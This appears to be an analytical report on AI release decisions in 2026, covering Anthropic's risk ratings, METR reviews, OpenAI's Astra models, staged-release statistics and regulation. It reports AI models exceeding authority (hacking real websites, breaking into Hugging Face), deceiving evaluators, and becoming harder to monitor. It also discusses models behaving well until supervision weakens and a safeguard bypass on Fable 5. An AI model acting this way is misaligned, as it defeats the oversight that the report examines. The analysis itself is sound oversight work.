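In June, before the release of the next model, Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tried to find the upper limit of its abilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so METR could not set an upper limit. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the failures it saw, such as misreading subtle instructions, and on the trend across earlier models, which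 a little extra information from Anthropic seemed to confirm. METR called the evaluation preliminary. Its judgement was reasonable, but it relied partly on information from the company it was checking.

The approval of Mythos Preview comes closest to the second reading, that the company considers the probability of harm low enough to proceed. Anthropic considered the chance of an attempt and the chance that it would succeed, admitted that the risk had gone up, and went ahead. It gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether "higher than for previous models" meant a tenth higher or ten times higher.

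### From "very low" to "low"

On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, led with the company's decision to raise its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings. The ratings had risen gradually over four reports:

| Report | Main models | Misalignment or sabotage | Automated research |
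| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Not covered |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Not covered |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low | Low |

Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company chose "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

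According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. From this it infers that widespread and serious misalignment would have become apparent by now, and that monitoring would probably catch and limit rarer kinds. It also claims that eight specific pathways cover the dangers well enough. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the later claims fail if the first is false.

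Mowshowitz accepts the first claim for now but doubts that eight pathways are enough, since a capable model might do harm in a way that nobody had listed. His best evidence concerns monitoring. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. In safety-case terms, this is an undermining defeater for the claim that the company would notice a model misbehaving. Anthropic may watch its internal work more closely than its tests, so the claim isn't refuted, but the company needs to explain why the same thing could not happen in its internal work.

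Outside review of this part of the report was limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could therefore test whether the report's conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but they could not discover evidence it left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review but did not.

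Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the draft. The review took 24 minutes and was mostly favourable, but it described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and criticised Anthropic for fully redacting an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. A model's favourable comments about the safety of its own family deserve little weight, for the same reasons that deference to AI advisers is the most demanding kind of safety argument. The criticisms are more useful because Anthropic's staff could check them against the records without trusting the model.

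According to the same review, senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. "Low" therefore looks more like an estimate accepted out of caution, like the high one that the house builders in Bratman's example agreed to plan on, than a belief that everyone shared. But the higher rating had little visible effect on deployment. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, and Anthropic's policy does not require an automatic stop at a rating of "low".

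### Eleven months without filters

The same report disclosed a failure in the safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic had relied on new filters to make Claude Opus 4 acceptable to release in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from that month until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what would have been blocked.

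Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but had vetted many of them too loosely to stop even people with basic training who wanted a weapon. Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its weaknesses.

To check whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from organised red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found a few that could have served either harmful or harmless purposes, but no clear misuse.

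This is decent evidence, but it is weakest for outside red-teamers, whose job would have been the natural cover for a careful attacker. The figures imply that they had 378 of the flagged conversations. If staff drew their sample of 30 from these and found no misuse, as many as about 35 of the 378 could still have been misuse, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people perhaps a week. The check also excludes anything that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That may be right, since making a weapon takes much more than a short conversation.

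The consequences for earlier decisions are more serious, because Anthropic's February report had not considered the contractor platforms at all. The company has now corrected its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". METR still thought the conclusion about Opus 4.6 was true despite the poor evidence for it, but this conclusion was too optimistic even though it had seemed well supported. Anthropic learned this only by finding the fault, and wrote that the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. That is also a reason to be less confident in later claims that the filters are adequate.

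Anthropic's assurance about the filters fits the first reading of a sign-off. The company made a claim about its safeguards, and when the claim turned out to be wrong, it said so and fixed the fault.

### A threshold at a factor of two

Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low in August, up from very low in February. The investment site Webull reported that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its clearest tests had stopped registering improvements. The main question this time was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. The public report described the work as "significantly faster", but not yet by the factor of 2 that Anthropic's policy sets as its threshold.

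The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it "seems plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used the private report to calculate a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

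METR then spent August to late October examining unpublished test scores, training data and staff interviews, but had no access to the unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Because the central estimate is so close to the threshold of 2 and the range is wide, the chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold is about one half.

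So the answer depends mainly on who has to prove what. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, that much doubt would have counted as crossing the threshold. In August, Anthropic instead treated the threshold as not crossed because its best estimate fell just short. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. The disagreement was about the warning sign, which is supposed to appear while the danger is still low.

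*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded from the published findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared it met on 10 November, but based this on what it expected from future models. Nine months earlier, its main evidence on the same subject had been a survey that could not detect a 40% chance.

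Outsiders cannot check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe how far they depended on redacted material. Readers who accept those conclusions are trusting METR about evidence they cannot see. This is better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

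Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" people make them and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report concedes that the company's models may significantly help people make such weapons but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz has stopped taking developers' thresholds literally. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions when a model is obviously dangerous, even if it has crossed no threshold. He thinks the companies' recent decisions have mostly been good. If he is right, the judgement of the people who made those decisions explains them better than the rules do.

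### The model that Anthropic did not release

Axios also reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than any the company had released. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a company test of how well models can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8%, and Mythos 5 50.3%.

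There is little evidence that Anthropic held the model back out of caution. Mowshowitz lists several possible reasons, including that the model might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors. Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on the model, so the decision was not based on full test results showing that it was unsafe.

Anthropic also used Model 2 inside the company. Keeping a model from the public removes most of the danger of biological misuse, but much of the danger of sabotage and runaway research comes from what a model does inside an AI company. Anthropic deployed its best research model internally with less testing than it would require for a public release. The three readings of a sign-off apply to this decision to use Model 2 internally, not to the decision to withhold it from release, because a company can decline to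 sell a model without any view on whether it is safe. Anthropic's overall rating of "low" is the closest thing to a published sign-off on the internal use.

### Two Astra models at OpenAI

OpenAI made its decisions about the Astra models after agents it was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It also delayed a release that week, citing a safety review. Its new approach called for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

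OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The model had better alignment scores than before, but people and software monitoring it were less able to tell when it was misbehaving. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's deception and unauthorised actions.

A better alignment score is harder to interpret when monitorability has weakened, because graders may be missing more of the misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks and graders catch 80% of the cases, so they record a rate of 0.8%. If its successor misbehaves just as often but graders catch only 40%, they record 0.4%, half the earlier rate, although the behaviour hasn't changed. The Google training run in which a penalty reached the model's reasoning produced a more extreme version of this. Weaker monitorability affects the score less if graders can judge the outcome directly, for example by checking whether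 a file was deleted. It still matters after release, when tasks are no longer set up by someone who knows what to look for.

The difference between the two decisions reflects what tests can show. When a model deceives someone or exceeds its authority in a test, the testers have direct evidence that it does such things, and no number of good results cancels that out. Weaker monitorability is only a reason to doubt the good results. The company has no incident to point to, so a team that wants to launch can reasonably say that nobody has shown anything wrong with the model.

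But if a company stops a release over misconduct it can see, and proceeds when misconduct becomes harder to see, it will tend to favour models that hide misconduct. OpenAI could avoid this by treating a loss of monitorability as a failure in itself, and by requiring better alignment scores from models that are harder to monitor. If graders catch half the share of cases they used to, the recorded rate of misbehaviour would have to fall by more than half to count as an improvement.

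Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra required only that the observed behaviour undermine the case for release, not a belief that the model would cause a disaster. Releasing GPT-6 Astra required more. If OpenAI's advisers were confident that the model was better aligned, they also needed grounds to think that the improvement was larger than the loss of visibility could explain. Without those grounds, the release was closer to the third reading, in which a company proceeds as if the model were safe.

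### Doubts among staff

In November, Axios reported that some staff doubted whether unreleased models could be released safely. Such reports are hard to weigh. Employees have seen evidence that outsiders have not, but outsiders cannot tell from a general expression of doubt what that evidence was or how strong it is. Employees who are worried may also be more willing to talk to a journalist.

The reports are relevant to what a company means when it says it believes a model is safe. Anthropic's leaders disagreed about a single rating in August, and the public learned of the disagreement only because a model mentioned it in its review of the draft. METR's advice on the Opus 4.6 survey suggests a way to record such disagreement. Before each release, a developer could ask everyone who worked on the tests to estimate anonymously the probability that the model is unsafe, using any figure they liked,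 and publish all the answers alongside the decision.

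## Can staged release justify the trust it starts with?

Public use of Claude Opus 4.6 provided better evidence about whether the model could automate AI research than the staff survey Anthropic relied on when releasing it. Staged release collects that kind of evidence without exposing everyone to the risk at once. The developer lets a few people use the model, watches what happens, and widens access if nothing goes wrong.

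*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) makes a similar proposal for cars. Traditional safety engineers assume the first unit they deploy is already safe enough for mass production. Koopman and Wagner doubted that anyone could show this in advance for a system that relies on machine learning. They were willing to accept some uncertainty at launch if the expected level of safety was acceptable and feedback from use would quickly reduce the uncertainty.

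The developer needs some reason to trust the model before the first stage of release begins, because later evidence can't undo the risk that people in that stage bear.

### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it at first declined to publish in full because it feared misuse. According to The Decoder, the company changed its position in May, published successively larger versions, and released the full model in November. The feared harms never appeared, perhaps partly because other developers had by then produced alternatives, so nobody can tell how much the staging helped. Each stage also introduced a more capable model, so the lack of harm from one version was weak evidence that the next would be safe.

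*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places this approach on a scale with six levels of access. At the most closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the system. The next three levels are staged release, use through a simple interface on the developer's servers, and use through a programming interface. The last two are models that people can download and systems whose training data and code are public too. Greater openness lets more outsiders study a system and stops a few companies from holding all the power, but it gives the developer less control.

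Solaiman found no standard length for a stage. She thought substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A developer may not get that long. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

### Access tiers in 2026

In 2026 developers have mostly varied who can use a model and with which safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the public in April, partly because they were so good at getting past cyber defences. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* describes Fable 5 as a locked-down version of Mythos 5, which stayed restricted. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fable 5 came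 with classifiers that block requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* notes that the service falls back on an older model, Opus 4.8, for high-risk requests.

Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune that the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". That is a reason to trust the guardrails. Anthropic may have learned a good deal about what the models could do during the restricted stage, but it could not learn from a small group of approved customers how well the guardrails would hold up against the public.

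OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers would get it "in the coming days". A few days are enough to find out whether the service crashes or the filters block too much ordinary work, but hardly enough to discover a rare form of misuse.

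OpenAI was more careful with Astra's advanced cyber abilities, offering them to a small group of testers before extending them to defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. It also started with stricter safeguards than it eventually wanted. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitors can stop a task when the model seems to be exceeding its authority. The company expected these measures to interrupt some legitimate work and planned to adjust them. OpenAI should treat relaxing a safeguard as a new stage, even if the customers are the same, because the earlier record came from a more tightly controlled system.

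### Anthropic's pause and its 14-day wait

In November Anthropic disclosed that it had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

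The pause ends when a condition is met, which makes it more useful than a fixed delay. But outsiders would need to know what standard the classifiers must meet to tell whether Anthropic had met it or had ended the pause out of impatience.

Limiting internal use addresses a weakness in the usual order of stages, which begins with the developer's own staff. That order makes sense for misuse, since employees are easier to vet than the public. But much of the danger of sabotage arises inside the company, as it did with Mythos Preview, so the first stage may be the most dangerous for sabotage. Axios reported in August that Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, autonomous work and generating data.

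Under an experimental rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's steps as a start on following the legislation he proposes, which includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI, with a suggested initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to keep pace with one another, and adds that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

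Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the effects of waiting periods for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's separate decision to start training its next model at least six weeks late would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

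Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost laughably short. He calculated that they would add up to 84 days over six more generations of models, and he wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally. Even someone who rejects that demand can object that the rule, as he quotes it, sets a length of time but no test for the model to pass. Anthropic will probably learn something in 14 days, but the wait makes its next decision more justified only if what it learns could change that decision.

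### How fast a clean record lets a release grow

Early use can be very informative because much of the risk often comes from the possibility that the safety argument is wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which engineers are 90% sure of an argument that puts the chance of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission. If the argument is wrong, the chance is 1 in 100. The overall chance is about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. A thousand missions without a mishap would practically rule out the rate of 1 in 100 and bring the overall chance down to about 1 in 7 million. But the chance of a mishap during those missions is about 10%.

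Usually nobody knows what the failure rate would be if the argument were wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how quickly a developer can expand deployment without knowing that rate. Their example was a fleet of self-driving vehicles, but the method also applies to other systems.

Let *P* be the analysts' confidence, before anyone uses the model, that it has no dangerous fault. Suppose it then gets through *n* uses without a dangerous failure, and the developer plans a next stage of *k* times *n* uses. If the model does have a fault, let *y* be the chance that it would have got through the first *n* uses anyway. The chance of at least one dangerous failure in the next stage is

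(1 − *P*)(*y* − *y*¹⁺ᵏ) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*y*).

The numerator is the chance that the model has a fault that stays hidden for *n* uses and appears in the next stage. The denominator is the chance of a clean record so far, with or without a fault. Since nobody knows *y*, the analysts use the value that gives the worst result, as in the conservative methods for testing before release. The answer then depends only on *P* and *k*, so a developer with a record ten times as long can make the next stage ten times as large at the same risk.

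The table gives values of *P* and *k* from Bishop and colleagues that keep the chance of a failure in the next stage to about 5% at worst. The last column follows from those values.

| Confidence before any use that there is no dangerous fault | Largest next stage, as a share of the clean record | Stages needed to make the record ten times as long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 4% | 59 |
| 50% | 20% | 13 |
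| 72% | 50% | 6 |
| 82% | 100% | 4 |
| 90% | 300% | 2 |

Suppose a developer starts out 50% confident, and vetted testers have used its model 100,000 times without a dangerous failure. The next stage can have 20,000 uses. If these are clean, the record grows to 120,000 uses and the following stage can have 24,000. After 13 clean stages, the record is about 1.07 million uses. The worst-case chance of a failure in each stage is at most about 5%.

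The whole programme is less than 95% safe, because the worst-case chance of a failure somewhere in the 13 stages, judged before the first one begins, is about 40%. That is roughly what it would be if the developer had allowed all the uses at once. The advantage of staging is that the developer can stop after the first failure. For example, a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses has about a 37% chance of staying hidden during the initial testing. If the developer then opened the model to a million uses a day, it could expect about ten failures on the first day. With stages, it would probably stop after one failure, provided that it noticed the failure.

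Once many people are using the model, even a long record supports only a short period of further use. With 1.07 million clean uses, the developer in the example can allow another 214,000, which is about five hours at a million uses a day. If those hours are clean, the permitted period grows, but the model would have to run at this rate for about five months before the developer could approve another month in advance.

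Bishop and colleagues found the same effect with vehicles. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period for which it can be 95% confident of no mishaps drops to 10 months when production starts. If it adds only three a month in the first year of production, that period never falls below 15.4 months.

The method also depends heavily on *P*, which has to come from somewhere other than the record, and developers can be badly wrong about it. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite expensive development and checking. For complex systems, they expect confidence that failures are very rare, but not much confidence that there are no faults. In that case, the simple version of the method works only for a short time. A frontier model will certainly fail at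 something, so a developer can most plausibly have a high *P* for a specific danger that the model seems unable to cause.

A single dangerous failure reduces the confidence to zero, because it proves that the model has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when even one serious accident would be alarming. Their method no longer works later, when a large fleet of acceptably safe cars is bound to have some accidents, and they had not yet found a method for the period in between.

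### Drugs sold on provisional evidence

Medicine has a much longer record of approving products first and confirming their benefits later. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the company shows that it improves an indirect measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can then sell the drug while it runs confirmatory trials to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

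Companies have often been slow to finish these trials. The inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022). Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date.

The results have also been mixed. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals more than five years after they were granted. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven remained undecided.

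Removing a drug can be slow even after a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. According to a large trial published in 2019, the drug did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023 because the manufacturer contested the withdrawal. A company already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that might end its sales. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and made withdrawal quicker.

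Unlike drug companies, AI developers can cut off access to a model on their own servers within hours. The drug system is otherwise stricter. A confirmatory trial tests the same drug that patients are taking, usually against a comparison group, and must answer a question set in advance. If a third of unfinished trials run late even under those conditions, a developer's informal promise to learn from use deserves less confidence.

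### Where learning from use breaks down

**Rare and irreversible harms.** Staging limits what happens after the first failure, so it helps little if that failure could kill thousands of people. In the example above, with 50% confidence and 100,000 clean uses, a developer who wanted the worst-case chance of a failure in the next stage to be 1 in 10,000 could allow only about 36 uses in that stage. Some harms also take a long time to appear. Someone who gets help with a virus in January might not release it until the following year, so a record that looks clean in March may already contain the failure. For such harms, developers have to look for dangerous requests and answers rather than wait for an attack.

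Users can differ between the stages of a release. Bishop and colleagues warn that tests in summer are a poor basis for predictions about winter, and vetted security companies are similarly unlike the public. A developer can safely start with these companies because they are unlikely to misuse the model, but for the same reason their good behaviour reveals little about what criminals would do with it. Choosing the first users at random from the public would give a more representative sample, but it might still reveal little about misuse. If one user in 100,000 is dangerous, a stage with 10,000 randomly chosen users has about a 90% chance of including none.

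The formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same across stages. But a model with harmful aims might do better by behaving well until it has more users, weaker supervision or more important work, and developers publish enough about their tiers for a later model to learn how they work. A safe model and a dangerous one that was waiting would then both produce a clean record at a restricted stage, and more use of the same kind would not distinguish them. The developer also can't count on early trust to improve the model, as therapeutic trust is supposed to improve a person.

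**New models arrive before anyone understands the last one.** Mythos-class models went from restricted access to general release in about two months, and the public received a different version. Bishop and colleagues allow an old record to count towards a changed system if there is convincing evidence that the change did not make it less safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends this reasoning to new versions of a vehicle and to new environments, using whatever assessors know about how the failure rates are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later methods, which help when there is little experience since the change. But AI developers can't assume that each change is an improvement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then held back its successor because of deception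 and unauthorised actions.

Solaiman notes that users of a downloadable model can disable its filters, and that the developer has difficulty tracking misuse. If a failure appears a month after publication, the developer can issue a warning but cannot end the stage, because it cannot recall the weights. A developer should therefore never publish weights to find out whether publishing them is safe. It has to finish gathering that evidence while the model is still on its own servers.

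### What makes a stage a test

A stage counts as a test only if some result would stop the developer from widening access. The developer therefore needs to write down a question before the stage begins. "Does anything go wrong?" is too vague, because a developer that looks less carefully will find fewer problems.

Suppose a developer gives a model with strong cyber abilities to 200 security companies and wants to know how often a customer could use it against someone else's network without the monitoring staff noticing within a day. A real customer might not try this for years, so the developer could have testers pose as ordinary customers and make 300 attempts against copies of real networks. If the staff catch every attempt within a day, the developer can be 95% confident that they would miss at most about 1% of attempts like these. The result would also be useful for the next stage because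 it doesn't rely on the first customers being honest, though the testers would need to be as inventive as real attackers.

The developer has to set the stopping rule before seeing any results. In this example, the rule might be to close the tier after one missed attempt, repair the monitoring and restart the count from zero. Without such a rule, a team that misses two attempts can explain them away as unusual, or keep adding trials until the average looks acceptable. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a stronger version for the whole industry. When a model failed a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work, other developers would be told of the failure and pause related work, and they would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

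Finally, the developer must be able and willing to withdraw the model. Anthropic showed in June that withdrawal is technically easy. Three days after launching Fable 5, it suspended access for all users to comply with a US government order barring foreign nationals from using that model or Mythos 5. Withdrawing a model voluntarily is harder, and becomes more so at each stage as more customers build their work around it. The delays with drugs like Makena suggest making approval temporary from the start. Access at each stage could end on a fixed date unless the developer had answered that stage's question by then. If a test were late or inconclusive, the developer would lose its customers instead of continuing to serve them on provisional evidence.

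## Do regulators judge the evidence or trust the developer?

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has judged the evidence for it. No law in the European Union or the United States makes a developer get similar approval before releasing a frontier model. The rules mostly require developers to describe how they manage severe risks and to report what they find. Regulators therefore work with evidence that the developer chose, collected and wrote up. Whether they can judge it depends on how much they see, what standard they apply, and whether they can stop a release.

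### Europe's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Most of them have signed a code that explains how to comply. Its safety chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to determine that the systemic risks are acceptable before it puts a model on the market.

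The developer first divides each main risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide what is acceptable, then applies them to the model with a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer has to add safeguards or restrict the model, then repeat the assessment before going ahead.

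The developer both sets the standard and decides whether the model meets it. One company might treat cyber risk as acceptable until a model can break into a small company's network unaided, while another might accept it until the model can break into a bank's. Both could follow the code if they justified their choice. The code requires methods that are at least "state-of-theart", so regulators can compare a weak framework with a better one, but it sets no limit on the risk itself.

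The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, sees much more than the public does. It gets the developer's unredacted framework and a report on each model. In the report, the developer must justify the decision to proceed, describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and include all relevant test results, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples have about a 97% chance of revealing a fault that affects half the trials, but only about a 5% chance of revealing one that affects one trial in a hundred, so the AI Office will often need to use its power to ask for more.

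Developers must also have independent evaluators test the model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. But the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases.

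A developer can release a model without the AI Office's agreement. European regulators can judge the evidence, but the release rests on the developer's judgement unless they intervene. To require safeguards under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission needs an evaluation that has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says a developer can offer commitments during the talks, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

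### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

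The law has no test of whether a model is too dangerous to release. A developer could honestly report a 1% chance of disaster and still release the model if its own framework allowed this. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, so a developer with good grounds for a false belief has a defence.

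California therefore regulates honesty more than safety. That still matters, because breaking a promise in a framework used to damage only a company's reputation and can now be illegal. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company that size takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", leaving courts to decide how much risk was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and the legislature agreed to remove the ban and bring the bill close to California's law. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents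 within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers but will have no general power to block a release.

### The American framework nobody can read

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a federal system based on cooperation. Officials were to create a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could help the government choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

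The order gives a way to decide which models deserve attention, but sets no standard for whether a model is safe enough to release. The full framework might contain one. The government finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details should stay secret, but argues that the government should disclose what evidence it needs to designate a model as covered.

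*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got clearance for a broad launch about two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that such a framework is voluntary in name only, because two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the request, the government had shown what it could do to a company that displeased it.

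### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

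The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon after that the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it.

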